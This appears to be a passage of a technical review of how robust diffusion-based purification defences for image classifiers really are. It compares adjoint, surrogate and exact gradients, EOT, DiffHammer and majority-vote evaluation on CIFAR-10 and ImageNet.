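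How AutoAttack ends its search may matter more. Croce and colleagues point out that once it finds a misclassification, it does not try to make it more confident, and that by default it returns the original image if it finds none. This is harmless against a deterministic network, but a random purifier draws new noise every time, so an image that barely crosses the classifier's boundary under one draw can easily fall back under the next.

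### Smaller drops under other conditions

Measured robustness fell less in Lee and Kim's other tests of DiffPure. The table compares those results with the original adjoint results, for attacks that limit the change to each pixel ($\ell_\infty$) and for attacks that limit the overall size of the change ($\ell_2$).

| Data set, limit and classifier | AutoAttack, adjoint | AutoAttack, surrogate | PGD, surrogate |
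|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29% | 66.06% | 51.13% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 78.58% | 81.70% | 79.45% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5, WideResNet-70-16 | 80.60% | 83.06% | 82.97% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255, ResNet-50 | 40.93% | not reported | 38.71% |

The larger CIFAR-10 classifier shows the same pattern under the per-pixel limit. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, the surrogate attacks left accuracy one to three points higher than the adjoint attack did. This does not show that the adjoint gradient was accurate, because a small budget limits how far an attack can lower accuracy with any gradient. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size 1.74, about three and a half times the 0.5 allowed here. Even with exact gradients, Du and colleagues lowered DiffPure's accuracy only to 77.65%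 under this limit.

The two-point drop on ImageNet in 2023 reflects the coarseness of the surrogate attack more than the accuracy of the adjoint attack. Lee and Kim used only 20 PGD updates, and memory limited them to ten evaluations of the diffusion model per purification, whereas DiffPure takes about 150. Du and colleagues later measured 22% robustness for the same type of classifier, using exact gradients on 100 images.

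### A purifier whose exact gradient was affordable

The cleanest comparison uses the deterministic version of DiffPure. It replaces the random reverse process with the probability flow equation,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\left[x + s_\theta(x,t)\right],$$

which has no noise term and gives the score half the weight it has in the random version. The defence still adds noise to the image before denoising it. Lee and Kim ran it in ten steps of 0.01, few enough for ordinary backpropagation.

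Under PGD, this purifier's robust accuracy was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones. Lee and Kim used the same attack, purifier and step size in both runs, so the 34.5-point gap comes from how they computed the gradient. Even the four-step surrogate, which gave 36.41%, made the attack much stronger than the adjoint method did with the defence's own step size.

This result conflicts with an earlier test in which Nie and colleagues attacked their own deterministic version with AutoAttack and adjoint gradients, and measured robustness of 39.86%. The adjoint method apparently worked well for them, but it overestimated robustness by more than 30 points when Lee and Kim used it on nearly the same defence. The two tests used different attacks and step sizes. Nie and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 in all their experiments.

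The Gaussian purifier shows how the step size could matter this much. A denoising step of length $\Delta$ multiplies a small change in its input by

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,\Delta\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t^2} - 1\right),$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noised data. As in the random version, the exact and adjoint derivatives are products that share all but one of their factors. The adjoint product includes the factor at time 0, where $\sigma_t^2$ is smallest and the score changes fastest, and the purifier itself never takes a step from there.

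The next table gives the adjoint derivative divided by the exact one, for Euler steps, $t^* = 0.1$ and the usual noise schedule. A ratio of 1 means the two derivatives are equal. The values come from the formula, not from either paper.

| Variance of the data | Steps of 0.01 | Steps of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 0.0001 | −4.4 | 0.50 |

A variance of 0.0001 corresponds to a standard deviation of slightly more than one brightness level, which is plausible for some fine patterns in photographs. For such a pattern, the adjoint method with long steps returns a derivative with the wrong sign and more than four times the correct size. With short steps, the derivative has the right sign but is too small. An image has many fine patterns, and a classifier can be very sensitive to them, so these errors could give the gradient the wrong sign at many pixels.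 A neural network would add reconstruction errors, which the Gaussian case leaves out and which also grow with the step size.

The choice of attack is a less likely explanation. On the random version of DiffPure with adjoint gradients, PGD and AutoAttack were less than four points apart, whereas here the attack alone would have to account for 30 points. The attack could still be the cause, because the standard version of AutoAttack is better suited to a nearly deterministic defence than to a random one. Running PGD with adjoint gradients and steps of 0.001 would distinguish the two explanations, but neither paper reports that test. Lee and Kim's result therefore shows that the adjoint method can fail badly on a ten-step purifier, but not whether it fails on the same purifier with a hundred steps.

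The adjoint attack did poorly on the random version even with steps of 0.001, perhaps because noise moves the image further within each step than drift alone would.

Most of the random purifier's apparent advantage over the deterministic one seems to have come from its being harder to differentiate with the adjoint method. Nie and colleagues found a 31-point lead for the random version and attributed it to the protective effect of randomness. In Lee and Kim's figures, which use surrogate gradients for the random version and exact gradients for the deterministic one, the lead is 11 points. These purifiers take 100 and ten steps respectively, so the number of steps may contribute to the remaining lead.

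### SODEF and the value of adding a purifier

*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) gives a second case from outside diffusion models. It introduced SODEF, which inserts a neural differential equation between a classifier's feature extractor and its final layer. The equation has stable resting points, and the features of an image and its attacked copy should both flow to the same one. Systems that pull nearby paths together in this way are the hardest for the adjoint method to retrace.

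SODEF's designers built it on an adversarially trained classifier and attacked it through the adjoint method with AutoAttack.

| Classifier and gradient | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Base classifier without SODEF | 53.69% |
| SODEF, adjoint gradient | 57.76% |
| SODEF, direct backpropagation | 49.28% |

The designers reported the first two figures, and Lee and Kim measured the third. SODEF appeared to add four points to the base classifier's robustness when tested with adjoint gradients, but it lowered robustness by more than four points when tested with direct gradients. The drop of 8.5 points is small compared with DiffPure's, but it reversed the conclusion about whether the defence helps.

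Croce and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion without differentiating the equation. They made adversarial images for the base classifier and fed them to SODEF, which classified 52.2% of 1,000 images correctly, compared with 53.9% for the base classifier under AutoAttack. SODEF's designers had also tried a transfer attack, but they used AutoAttack to make the images. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, which happens often on a robust classifier, so most of the images they transferred were clean. When Croce and colleagues repeated this version of the attack, SODEF's accuracy was 60.9%.

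SODEF's designers had also checked it for gradient masking. They generated adversarial images on two substitute networks without the differential equation, found that these fooled SODEF less often than a direct white-box attack did, and concluded that the equation does not mask gradients. This check can detect a useless gradient, but it may miss an inaccurate one, because an attack using that gradient may still fool SODEF more often than images made on a different network.

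Lee and Kim saw the same reversal when they combined DiffPure with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues, using adjoint gradients, had found that purifying images before an adversarially trained classifier made it more robust. Lee and Kim used five denoising steps in both the purifier and the attack. One adversarially trained classifier had a robust accuracy of 69.03% without purification. Purification at $t^* = 0.1$ lowered this to 58.24%, and at $t^* = 0.2$ to 52.97%. A second classifier lost between one and four percentage points. These results don't support the earlier claim, though a hundred-step purifier might have done better, since Lee and Kim found elsewhere that more denoising steps can help the defence.

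### Exact gradients on DiffPure itself

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) attacked the random version of DiffPure with exact gradients, obtained by checkpointing. The attack used the larger WideResNet-70-16 classifier, 512 CIFAR-10 images and PGD with 200 updates. Each update averaged the gradient over ten noise draws and moved each pixel by 1/255. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 44.53%, compared with the 71.29% that Nie and colleagues had reported for that classifier.

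Both the attack and the gradient change in this comparison, but Lee and Kim's results for the same classifier help to separate their effects. Robust accuracy was 71.29% under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, 66.06% under AutoAttack with surrogate gradients, and 51.13% under PGD with surrogate gradients. Chen and colleagues measured 44.53% under PGD with exact gradients, even though they averaged only half as many noise draws. The difference between the two PGD results suggests that the surrogate weakened the attack by about six or seven percentage points. This estimate is rough because the two studies also used different images and step sizes.

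Chen and colleagues also report a drop under the $\ell_2$ limit, from 80.60% to 75.59%, but Nie and colleagues measured the first figure at $t^* = 0.075$, while the second comes from a purifier that adds more noise, at $t^* = 0.125$. At $t^* = 0.1$, measured robustness under the exact-gradient attack was 72.65%. Without an exact-gradient test at 0.075, the effect of the gradient under this limit remains uncertain.

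Chen and colleagues examined the successful attacks and found that the diffusion model had left part of the perturbation in place, rather than turning the image into a picture of another class. The classifier was still vulnerable to what remained. An attacker therefore needs a gradient that reflects which changes survive purification.

Chen and colleagues tested their own defence less directly. It nudges each image towards higher probability under a diffusion model, then uses the same model as the classifier. They measured their headline robust accuracy of 75.67% with BPDA, because exact gradients through all five nudges would have required second derivatives and too much memory. With a single nudge they could use both methods, and robust accuracy was almost the same, at 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with BPDA. BPDA should work well for one small nudge, which stays close to the identity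 function. Five nudges could differ more from the identity, and the comparison with DiffPure, which was attacked with exact gradients, is not quite even.

Chen and colleagues' attack on DiffPure was probably not the strongest possible. They found that the gradient varied so much between noise draws that their own analysis recommended averaging 640 of them, but they used ten to save time. *ADBM* (2024) considers both their test and Lee and Kim's insufficient. It objects that the surrogate does not give the full gradient, and stresses that attacks on random defences need enough updates and enough noise samples.

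## What else can make an attack on a random purifier look weak?

Even an exact gradient through a random purifier can be a poor estimate of the gradient the attack needs, because it is computed for one set of noise draws and the purifier draws new noise when it receives the final image. Measured robustness therefore also depends on how many draws the attacker averages over and how many times the tester purifies the final image before deciding whether the attack worked.

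### Exact for one draw, noisy for the average

*Stochastic Security* (2020), which studies purifiers built on energy-based models, defines what the attacker has to fool. If $T(x)$ is the randomly purified image and $f$ gives the classifier's outputs, the defended classifier is

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T(x)}\left[f(T(x))\right].$$

The purified image changes from run to run, but $F$ is an average over all possible runs, so it stays the same. The paper argues that a tester should purify an adversarial image enough times to approximate $F$ before counting it as a success. Earlier tests typically purified the image either once or as many times as the attack did to compute its gradients, around 10 to 30.

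The attacker has to estimate the gradient in the same way. If one pixel's entry in the gradient has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across noise draws, the average of $m$ independent draws has standard deviation $s/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. PGD uses only the sign of this average. If the average is roughly normally distributed, its sign matches that of $\mu$ with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{m}\,|\mu|/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

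| Draws averaged | Sign right if $\lvert\mu\rvert/s = 0.1$ | Sign right if $\lvert\mu\rvert/s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 69% |
| 10 | 62% | 94% |
| 20 | 67% | 99% |
| 128 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 640 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The two ratios are illustrative, not measurements from DiffPure. They show that the usual 20 draws may be plenty for some pixels and far too few for others. Chen and colleagues recommended 640 draws based on their own analysis, and Kassis and colleagues used at most 128 on CIFAR-10.

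### More draws or more updates

An attacker with limited computing time can either average more draws at each update or make more updates. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compares the two while keeping the total number of gradients (updates times draws per update) fixed. Against a defence that rotates each image by a random angle, ten updates with five draws each and 50 updates with one draw each did equally well. Both fooled the classifier on every image when any wrong label counted, and on 99% of images when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label.

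They then revisited older defences that other researchers had broken with EOT, and attacked them with one draw per update.

| Random defence | Gradients per image with EOT | Attack success | Gradients per image without EOT | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping the image | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Rescaling and padding the image | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Switching off some of the network's activations | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |

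Gao and colleagues explain that an iterative attack already averages over the noise, because each update uses a new draw and the errors partly cancel across updates. For some of the defences, this worked only with smaller steps.

A calculation for one pixel shows why the step size matters. If the gradient's sign is right 54% of the time, as for a single draw in the table above, then with a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, PGD moves the pixel back and forth among only nine values. In the long run, the pixel is on the correct side of its original value 62% of the time, and further updates do not improve this. Averaging 20 draws raises the figure to 95%. Using one draw with steps of 0.5/255 raises it to 93% but takes many more updates. Lee and Kim's attack on DiffPure used steps of 0.007, or about 1.8/255, so it relied more on averaging than an attack with smaller steps would have.

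EOT helped when the defence was random enough. Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. With a budget of 1,000 gradients per image, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it made 100 updates that each averaged ten gradients, and on 34.8% when it made 1,000 updates that each used one. When they halved the standard deviation, the attack with one gradient per update worked well if it ran for longer.

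On the same scale, DiffPure's initial noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.26 on ImageNet, after correcting for how DiffPure scales down pixel values. This would place DiffPure nearer the case where averaging matters little. But the comparison is rough, because DiffPure also adds noise at every denoising step and its network can respond to noise in more complicated ways than a plain classifier does.

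Counting gradients also makes averaging look slower than it often is. Updates have to run one after another, but a graphics card can compute draws in parallel. Gao and colleagues note in the supplement to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that their measure reflects actual running time only when draws cannot run in parallel. On CIFAR-10, Kassis and colleagues computed ten draws as fast as one.

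### ADBM's test of DiffPure

*ADBM* tested directly whether more computation makes an attack on DiffPure stronger. The paper mainly presents a new diffusion model, trained to turn noised adversarial images into clean ones, but the researchers first wanted to measure DiffPure's robustness more reliably than Lee and Kim or Chen and colleagues had with their attacks.

Their own attack was PGD with exact gradients, computed using checkpointing. They ran it three times on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255, then doubled either the number of random draws or the number of PGD updates.

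| PGD updates | Draws per update | Robust accuracy of DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 45.83% ± 1.27 |
| 200 | 40 | 45.64% ± 1.14 |
| 400 | 20 | 46.16% ± 1.33 |

Neither change made a measurable difference. This suggests that the number of draws was not what limited the attack, though doubling the draws reduces the noise in the gradient by only 30%. Kassis and colleagues found that 10 to 20 draws are far too few for the gradient to settle. The two results may be compatible, since an attack can succeed while the gradient still has the wrong sign at many unimportant pixels.

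*ADBM* presents its result as an improvement on both earlier tests, listing their robust accuracies as 51.13% (Lee and Kim) and 53.52% (Chen and colleagues). But Chen and colleagues' own paper reports 44.53%, from an attack with ten draws. Compared with that figure, *ADBM*'s attack was no stronger, although it used twice as many draws. This again suggests that averaging over more draws would add little.

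The researchers also measured how much the purifier's randomness contributes by replacing the random DDPM sampler with the deterministic DDIM, keeping 100 steps in both. Robust accuracy was 45.83% with DDPM and 41.21% with DDIM. The gap is less than five points, compared with 11 in Lee and Kim's figures, which came from purifiers with different numbers of steps. Both versions still add noise before denoising, so the comparison measures only the effect of the noise that DDPM adds during denoising.

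It is hard to tell whether those five points come from protection or from a weaker attack. The plateau in *ADBM*'s test makes it less likely that ordinary sampling noise weakened the attack, but even a perfectly accurate average can mislead the attacker.

### When averaging cancels useful directions

EOT works best if one perturbation can fool the classifier for most noise draws. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is often not the case for diffusion purifiers. Some draws share a weakness that a single perturbation can exploit, but others need a different perturbation, and their gradients direct the attack away from that shared weakness. The paper calls this the gradient dilemma.

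Suppose that an attacker can only make one pixel brighter or darker. Brightening it fools the classifier for 60% of draws, and darkening it fools the classifier for the other 40%. If the loss has a slope of 2 in the larger group and −3 in the smaller one, the average gradient is

$$0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 3 = 0.$$

The attack leaves the pixel unchanged, although brightening it would succeed on 60% of purifications. Every gradient in this example is exact, and more draws would only bring the estimated average closer to zero. The attack fails because a higher average loss does not always mean more misclassifications, since the loss also depends on how confident each mistake is.

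Wang and colleagues also give a theorem stating that, for two such groups, EOT is less effective than attacking either group alone if the groups' best perturbations are far enough apart. The proof compares EOT's total loss over both groups with the targeted attack's loss on its own group, leaving out the targeted attack's loss on the other group. This omission matters because a loss can be negative, unlike a count of misclassifications. The theorem therefore illustrates the danger but doesn't prove that a targeted attack would fool the classifier more often.

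Their attack, DiffHammer, gives more weight to the draws that seem to share a weakness. Each update works as follows:

1. Purify the current image with ten noise draws, and compute the classifier's loss and its gradient $v_i$ at each purified image.
2. Use these gradients to estimate which change to the purified images would fool the classifier for as many draws as possible.
3. Give each draw a weight $q_i$ between 0 and 1, according to how likely that change is to fool the classifier.
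4. Average the gradients with these weights, and backpropagate the result through one representative purification.

With $J_i$ for the Jacobian of the purifier under draw $i$, and $\hat{J}$ for that of the representative draw, EOT and DiffHammer compute

$$g_{\text{EOT}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^{\top} v_i, \qquad g_{\text{DH}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\hat{J}^{\top}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i v_i .$$

Using a single Jacobian, which Wang and colleagues call gradient grafting, saves nine of the ten backward passes through the purifier. When they computed all ten passes, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell by another 3.5 points, but the gradients took about ten times as long. When they left out the purifier's Jacobian, as BPDA does, robust accuracy rose by 27 points.

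### How much of DiffHammer's gain comes from selection?

Wang and colleagues tested DiffHammer on 512 CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They purified each image ten times and reported the average accuracy and the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly all ten times. Besides DiffPure, the table covers GDMP, which uses the input image to guide denoising.

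| Attack | DiffPure, average | DiffPure, all ten correct | GDMP, average | GDMP, all ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% | 93.26% | 83.79% |
| BPDA | 70.74% | 36.72% | 80.57% | 51.95% |
| PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% | 49.41% | 36.91% |
| DMI | 45.64% | 25.20% | 43.40% | 32.42% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% | 41.64% | 27.54% |

DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's average accuracy ten points further than PGD with EOT did. It also came close to its best result within 10 to 30 updates, whereas the other attacks often had not done so after 150. These tests used a DiffPure with only 20 denoising steps and took gradients from a ten-step surrogate. Kassis and colleagues found that DiffHammer's code also mishandles the surrogate, so these tests compare attacks under imperfect gradients.

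Selecting draws may account for only part of the ten-point gain, because DiffHammer also blends each gradient with those from earlier updates, which reduces noise, and chooses its step size automatically. DMI, an attack designed to transfer between models, carries momentum from one update to the next but does not select draws, and it came within about three points of DiffHammer on DiffPure. The published experiments do not test DiffHammer with equal weights for all draws, which would have isolated the effect of selection.

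Wang and colleagues cite two other attacks, VMI and SVRE, as evidence that noise is not the main problem. Both are designed to reduce the variance of the gradient, and they left DiffPure's average accuracy at 50.55% and 59.12%, respectively. However, when Wang and colleagues adapted the attacks, they estimated the variance from gradients that leave out the purifier's Jacobian. Such gradients were much less effective in their other experiment, so this substitution may explain the poor results.

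They also report more direct signs of conflict between draws. When they divided the gradients into two groups, the groups differed clearly in direction. For 46.3% of images attacked through DiffPure, some of the ten purifications led to a misclassification and others did not. But an image close to the classifier's boundary would give mixed results even if the same perturbation were best for every draw. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand the cause of the dilemma, but they suggest that a class with several distinct kinds of members, such as breeds of dog, may pull the purified image in different directions.

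Kassis and colleagues reject the idea that draws fall into fixed groups. They argue that the perturbation influences every denoising step, so an attacker with correct gradients can change where the purifier sends the image under each draw. A draw that resists the attack at one point may become vulnerable later, so an attack that ignores it discards useful information. They prove that an ordinary gradient attack optimises the whole reverse process in this sense.

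This shows that the groups can change during an attack, but not that their gradients never conflict. In the one-pixel example, the gradients are correct and still cancel. DiffHammer also recomputes its weights at every update, so it does not assume that a draw keeps its weight. The experiments support the objection more strongly than the theorem does. When Kassis and colleagues gave DiffHammer and an ordinary attack the same corrected gradients, selecting draws brought no consistent advantage.

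### One purification, ten or a majority

An attack also has to be judged, and for a random purifier the verdict can depend on luck. Let $p$ be the probability that one purification of the final adversarial image leads to a misclassification. A single test counts the attack as successful with probability $p$. A worst-of-N test purifies the image $N$ times and counts any misclassification as a success, which happens with probability

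$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

Kassis and colleagues propose that the defence itself should purify several copies and take a majority vote. With ten copies, an attack then needs at least six misclassifications, if ties go to the correct label and all the wrong answers agree. The probability is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}.$$

If each purification of an adversarial image fails with probability $p = 0.1$, an attack tested once succeeds 10% of the time. In ten purifications, at least one fails 65% of the time, but six or more fail only about 0.015% of the time. The attack's measured success rate therefore depends on how many failures are required to count it as a success. The next table gives the attack's chance of success for other values of $p$.

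| Probability that one purification fails | Single test | Worst of 10 | Worst of 20 | Majority of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 18% | below 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 65% | 88% | 0.015% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 97% | 99.9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 38% |
| 0.7 | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 85% |

A majority vote protects images that are misclassified in fewer than half the draws, but does little for those that are usually misclassified. The correct label can also win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong answers are split between several classes. An attacker has to find a perturbation that works for most draws to defeat the vote, so conflicts between draws should matter more than in a worst-of-N test.

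Kassis and colleagues call testing each image once statistically invalid because one purification is weak evidence of an image's failure probability. That is true for an individual image, but the average over hundreds of images is an unbiased estimate of how often one submission would fool the classifier, provided that the attacker fixed the images beforehand. The average cannot distinguish between every image failing half the time and half the images failing every time, and these cases lead to very different results when the attacker can try repeatedly.

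DiffHammer's figures suggest that many images survive an attack almost every time, while others usually fail. DiffPure's average accuracy under PGD was 52.73%. If every image had the same chance of surviving, only 0.17% would survive all ten purifications, but 31.05% did.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), Liu and colleagues used a test between the single test and the usual worst-of-N test. As Kassis and colleagues describe it, the tester purifies the final adversarial image 20 times and counts the attack as successful if any purification fails. Kassis and colleagues consider this weaker than their own worst-of-ten test, which seems odd because 20 purifications give the attack more chances to succeed than ten.

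Kassis and colleagues repeat their ten purifications after every update and stop at the first failure, so an image may be purified up to 1,000 times over 100 updates. Even if each purification had only a 1% chance of failing, the attack would almost certainly count as a success, though a new submission of the same image would fool the classifier just 1% of the time. DiffHammer's algorithm also tests after every update and keeps the lowest result. Purifying the final image with fresh noise, as Du and colleagues did, would remove the advantage of repeated testing.

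### When an attacker can try again

The right test depends on what the attacker can do after making the image. Wang and colleagues give the example of a laboratory door that uses face recognition and allows five attempts. An attacker needs to get in only once, so the test should measure the chance that at least one of five purifications fails.

They prove that a tester needs at least as many purifications as the attacker has attempts in order to estimate this risk without bias. If a tester purifies an image $N$ times and sees $n$ failures, the unbiased estimate of the chance that it survives $M$ attempts is

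$$\binom{N-M}{n} \bigg/ \binom{N}{n}, \qquad N \ge M.$$

For example, an image that fails in two of 20 purifications has an estimated 24% chance of surviving ten attempts. Wang and colleagues found that using only one purification per image would overstate DiffPure's robustness to ten attempts by 17.9 percentage points.

Kassis and colleagues argue that many attackers have no fixed limit on attempts. Filters for spam, phishing or images of child abuse often treat each submission separately, so a sender can keep trying until one gets through. Any image with a nonzero chance of getting past the defence would eventually do so. A system that locks an account after a few failed attempts is better protected, but it can't control which noise the purifier draws on the attempts it allows.

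Repeated attempts also expose ordinary errors. Even without an attack, DiffPure labelled only 76.56% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in all ten runs, compared with an average accuracy of 90.98%. A worst-of-ten result therefore includes mistakes that the attack did not cause. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so repeating the test adds no errors. One adversarially trained classifier in Wang and colleagues' tests had a robust accuracy of 60.0% on its own. With DiffPure in front of it, average accuracy under PGD was 53.30%, and only 36.32% of images were classified correctly in all ten runs.

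## How much robustness is left under exact gradients?

Attacks with exact gradients leave DiffPure with a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 48% when the final image is purified once, and 17% when an attack counts as successful if any of ten purifications fails. Kassis and colleagues measured both figures using their DiffGrad module. They report no error bars, but with 256 test images, each figure has a standard error of two to three points.

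Researchers disagree about how useful this remaining robustness is. Kassis and colleagues conclude that diffusion purification is not a viable defence. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* attributes the robustness to the purifier's randomness, and *ADBM* presents evidence that retraining the diffusion model can increase robustness.

### A single purification

Single tests allow the most direct comparison with older results. For the WideResNet-28-10 classifier with a perturbation limit of 8/255, Nie and colleagues measured 70.64% robust accuracy using AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. Liu and colleagues measured 62.11% using AutoAttack with checkpointing. Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% using AutoAttack with DiffGrad, although they made only ten updates per image.

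The 14-point drop may come from better gradient code or from using 128 noise draws for each new gradient, since noise seems to weaken AutoAttack more than PGD. With a surrogate, Lee and Kim measured 63.60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD. Liu and colleagues' figure is close to 63.60%, so the defence's randomness may have made AutoAttack less effective in both evaluations, whatever the quality of the gradients.

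PGD with a surrogate had therefore already reached this level in 2023. Kassis and colleagues list that result as 48.28% and count their own attack as 0.23 points stronger. However, 48.28% is the mean that Lee and Kim report plus one standard deviation. Going by the mean of 46.84%, the surrogate attack was about one point stronger than the attack by Kassis and colleagues, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 1.44 points.

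Under a single test, a fine surrogate did about as well as the exact gradient, but its gradients may still have been less accurate. The surrogate attack made 200 updates with 20 draws each, or 4,000 gradients per image, while the exact-gradient attack made ten updates with 128 draws each, or 1,280. The additional updates may have made up for the errors in the surrogate's gradients.

Other attacks with exact gradients give similar results. *ADBM* reports 45.83% for the larger WideResNet-70-16, and Du and colleagues measured 42.75% on the smaller classifier after averaging its output over 50 purifications. These attacks used different code, numbers of updates and test images, so their agreement is good evidence that about 42% to 48% of images are still classified correctly under the best current exact-gradient attacks when the attacker has one attempt.

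### Twenty purifications of the final image

Liu and colleagues also purified each final image 20 times and counted the attack as successful if any of the purified copies was misclassified. Kassis and colleagues repeated this test with DiffGrad, using 20 updates and ten draws per gradient. The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy with the smaller classifier under both tests.

| Gradient code | Single test | Any of 20 purifications fails |
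|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpointing code | 62.11% | 56.25% |
| DiffGrad | 48.05% | 30.86% |

The gap between the two sets of gradients is 25.39 points under the stricter test. Extra noise draws cannot explain it, because the DiffGrad attack averaged over only ten draws in this test. Faulty gradients in the earlier code are therefore a more plausible explanation than they were after the single test. Other differences between the two implementations of AutoAttack could still contribute. Running the old gradient code inside the new attack would separate their effect from that of the gradients.

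The stricter test lowered robust accuracy by six points with the earlier code and by 17 with DiffGrad. After a weak attack, many images have almost no chance of being misclassified, so repeating the purification 20 times makes little difference to them. A stronger attack gives more images a moderate chance of being misclassified, and those images are likely to fail at least once in 20 tries. The effect of the test therefore depends on the quality of the gradient, and the total drop cannot be divided uniquely between the two. The two DiffGrad runs also used different numbers of updates and draws, so the 17-point drop is not purely an effect of the test.

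Repeated purification also exposes ordinary errors, so the 30.86% should be compared with a starting point of roughly 75%, judging by Wang and colleagues' result on clean images, rather than the 89% DiffPure reaches in a single test.

### The worst of ten

For the worst-of-ten test, Kassis and colleagues switched to the larger WideResNet-70-16. They report that robust accuracy fell from 36.91% with DiffHammer's gradients to 17.19% with DiffGrad. This difference of almost 20 points overstates the effect of the gradient, because the higher figure comes from PGD and the lower one from AutoAttack, and because Wang and colleagues, who developed DiffHammer, had attacked a version of DiffPure with fewer denoising steps.

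The table in Kassis and colleagues also seems to contain a copying error. It swaps two figures from Wang and colleagues, who report 31.05% for DiffPure and 36.91% for GDMP, a guided purifier. With the original figure, the drop is 14 points.

A closer comparison uses DiffHammer's attack in both cases. The attack left DiffPure with 22.66% robustness in the original paper and 10.16% with corrected gradients. This drop of 12.5 points is several times its standard error, although the versions of DiffPure still differ.

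DiffHammer did seven points better than ordinary AutoAttack when DiffGrad supplied the gradients. That gap corresponds to 18 of the 256 images, which is more than twice the standard error for two independent samples, though Kassis and colleagues dismiss differences of this size under the worst-of-ten test as random variation. Selecting noise draws may give a real advantage when one failure is enough. The advantage disappeared under a majority vote, where the two attacks differed by three images.

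### The majority of ten

Kassis and colleagues recommend a majority vote over ten purified copies as the defence. Its robust accuracy under the exact-gradient attack was 39.45%, more than twice the worst-of-ten figure for the same classifier. Both evaluations use the same gradient code, so the 22-point difference reflects how many copies must be misclassified before the attack stops and counts as successful.

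The same experiments include attacks with BPDA and with a surrogate, which isolate the effect of the gradient better than comparisons between papers.

| Gradient | Worst of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| Surrogate process | not reported | 43.75% |
| Exact, with DiffGrad | 17.19% | 39.45% |

Replacing BPDA with the exact gradient lowered robust accuracy by 16 points under the worst-of-ten test and by 33 under the majority vote. Even a poor attack can make at least one of the ten draws fail for many images, but it rarely makes most of them fail. The worst-of-ten test alone would therefore understate how much BPDA weakens an attack.

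The surrogate came much closer. Kassis and colleagues consider that it degrades the gradient only slightly, but that a single test can hide its disadvantage, since one unlucky draw may cause a misclassification even when most draws give the correct label. For example, suppose each purification of an image fails with probability 0.45 under the surrogate attack and 0.55 under the exact-gradient attack. The success rates differ by ten points in a single test. In a vote of ten purifications where the attack needs at least six failures, they are 26% and 50%, a difference of 24 points.

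The paper treats the measured difference of 4.3 points as unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better, but the difference corresponds to only 11 images. If the exact gradient broke 30 images that the surrogate missed, and the surrogate broke 19 that the exact gradient missed, the difference could be due to chance. The paper does not give these counts. Stronger support comes from Du and colleagues, who also found the surrogate weaker, by about nine points.

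### More copies in the vote

Kassis and colleagues then varied the number of purified copies while keeping the larger classifier and 100 updates. They averaged gradients over ten draws for the two smaller numbers of copies and over 128 draws for the largest.

| Copies purified | Robust accuracy if any failure counts | Robust accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% |
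| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% |

The vote became more robust as the defender added copies, even though using 128 copies also gave the attacker a steadier gradient. Further tests suggested little benefit beyond 128. On a graphics card with 40 GB of memory, purifying one CIFAR-10 image took 5.3 seconds with one copy, 6.5 with ten and 26.5 with 128.

Lee and Kim had found no such benefit. When they combined the outputs of several purification runs, accuracy on clean images rose but robust accuracy stayed about the same. Voting across runs also lowers accuracy on images that are misclassified in most runs, so it need not change average accuracy.

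The stopping rule may explain why the results differ. The attacks by Kassis and colleagues stop as soon as they succeed, so with one purified copy per update, a barely altered image has up to 100 chances to be misclassified by luck. Voting over 128 copies almost eliminates these lucky successes. The robust accuracy with voting, 47.72%, is close to the 45.83% that *ADBM* reports for the same classifier without voting. Some of the apparent gain from voting may therefore come from removing lucky successes.

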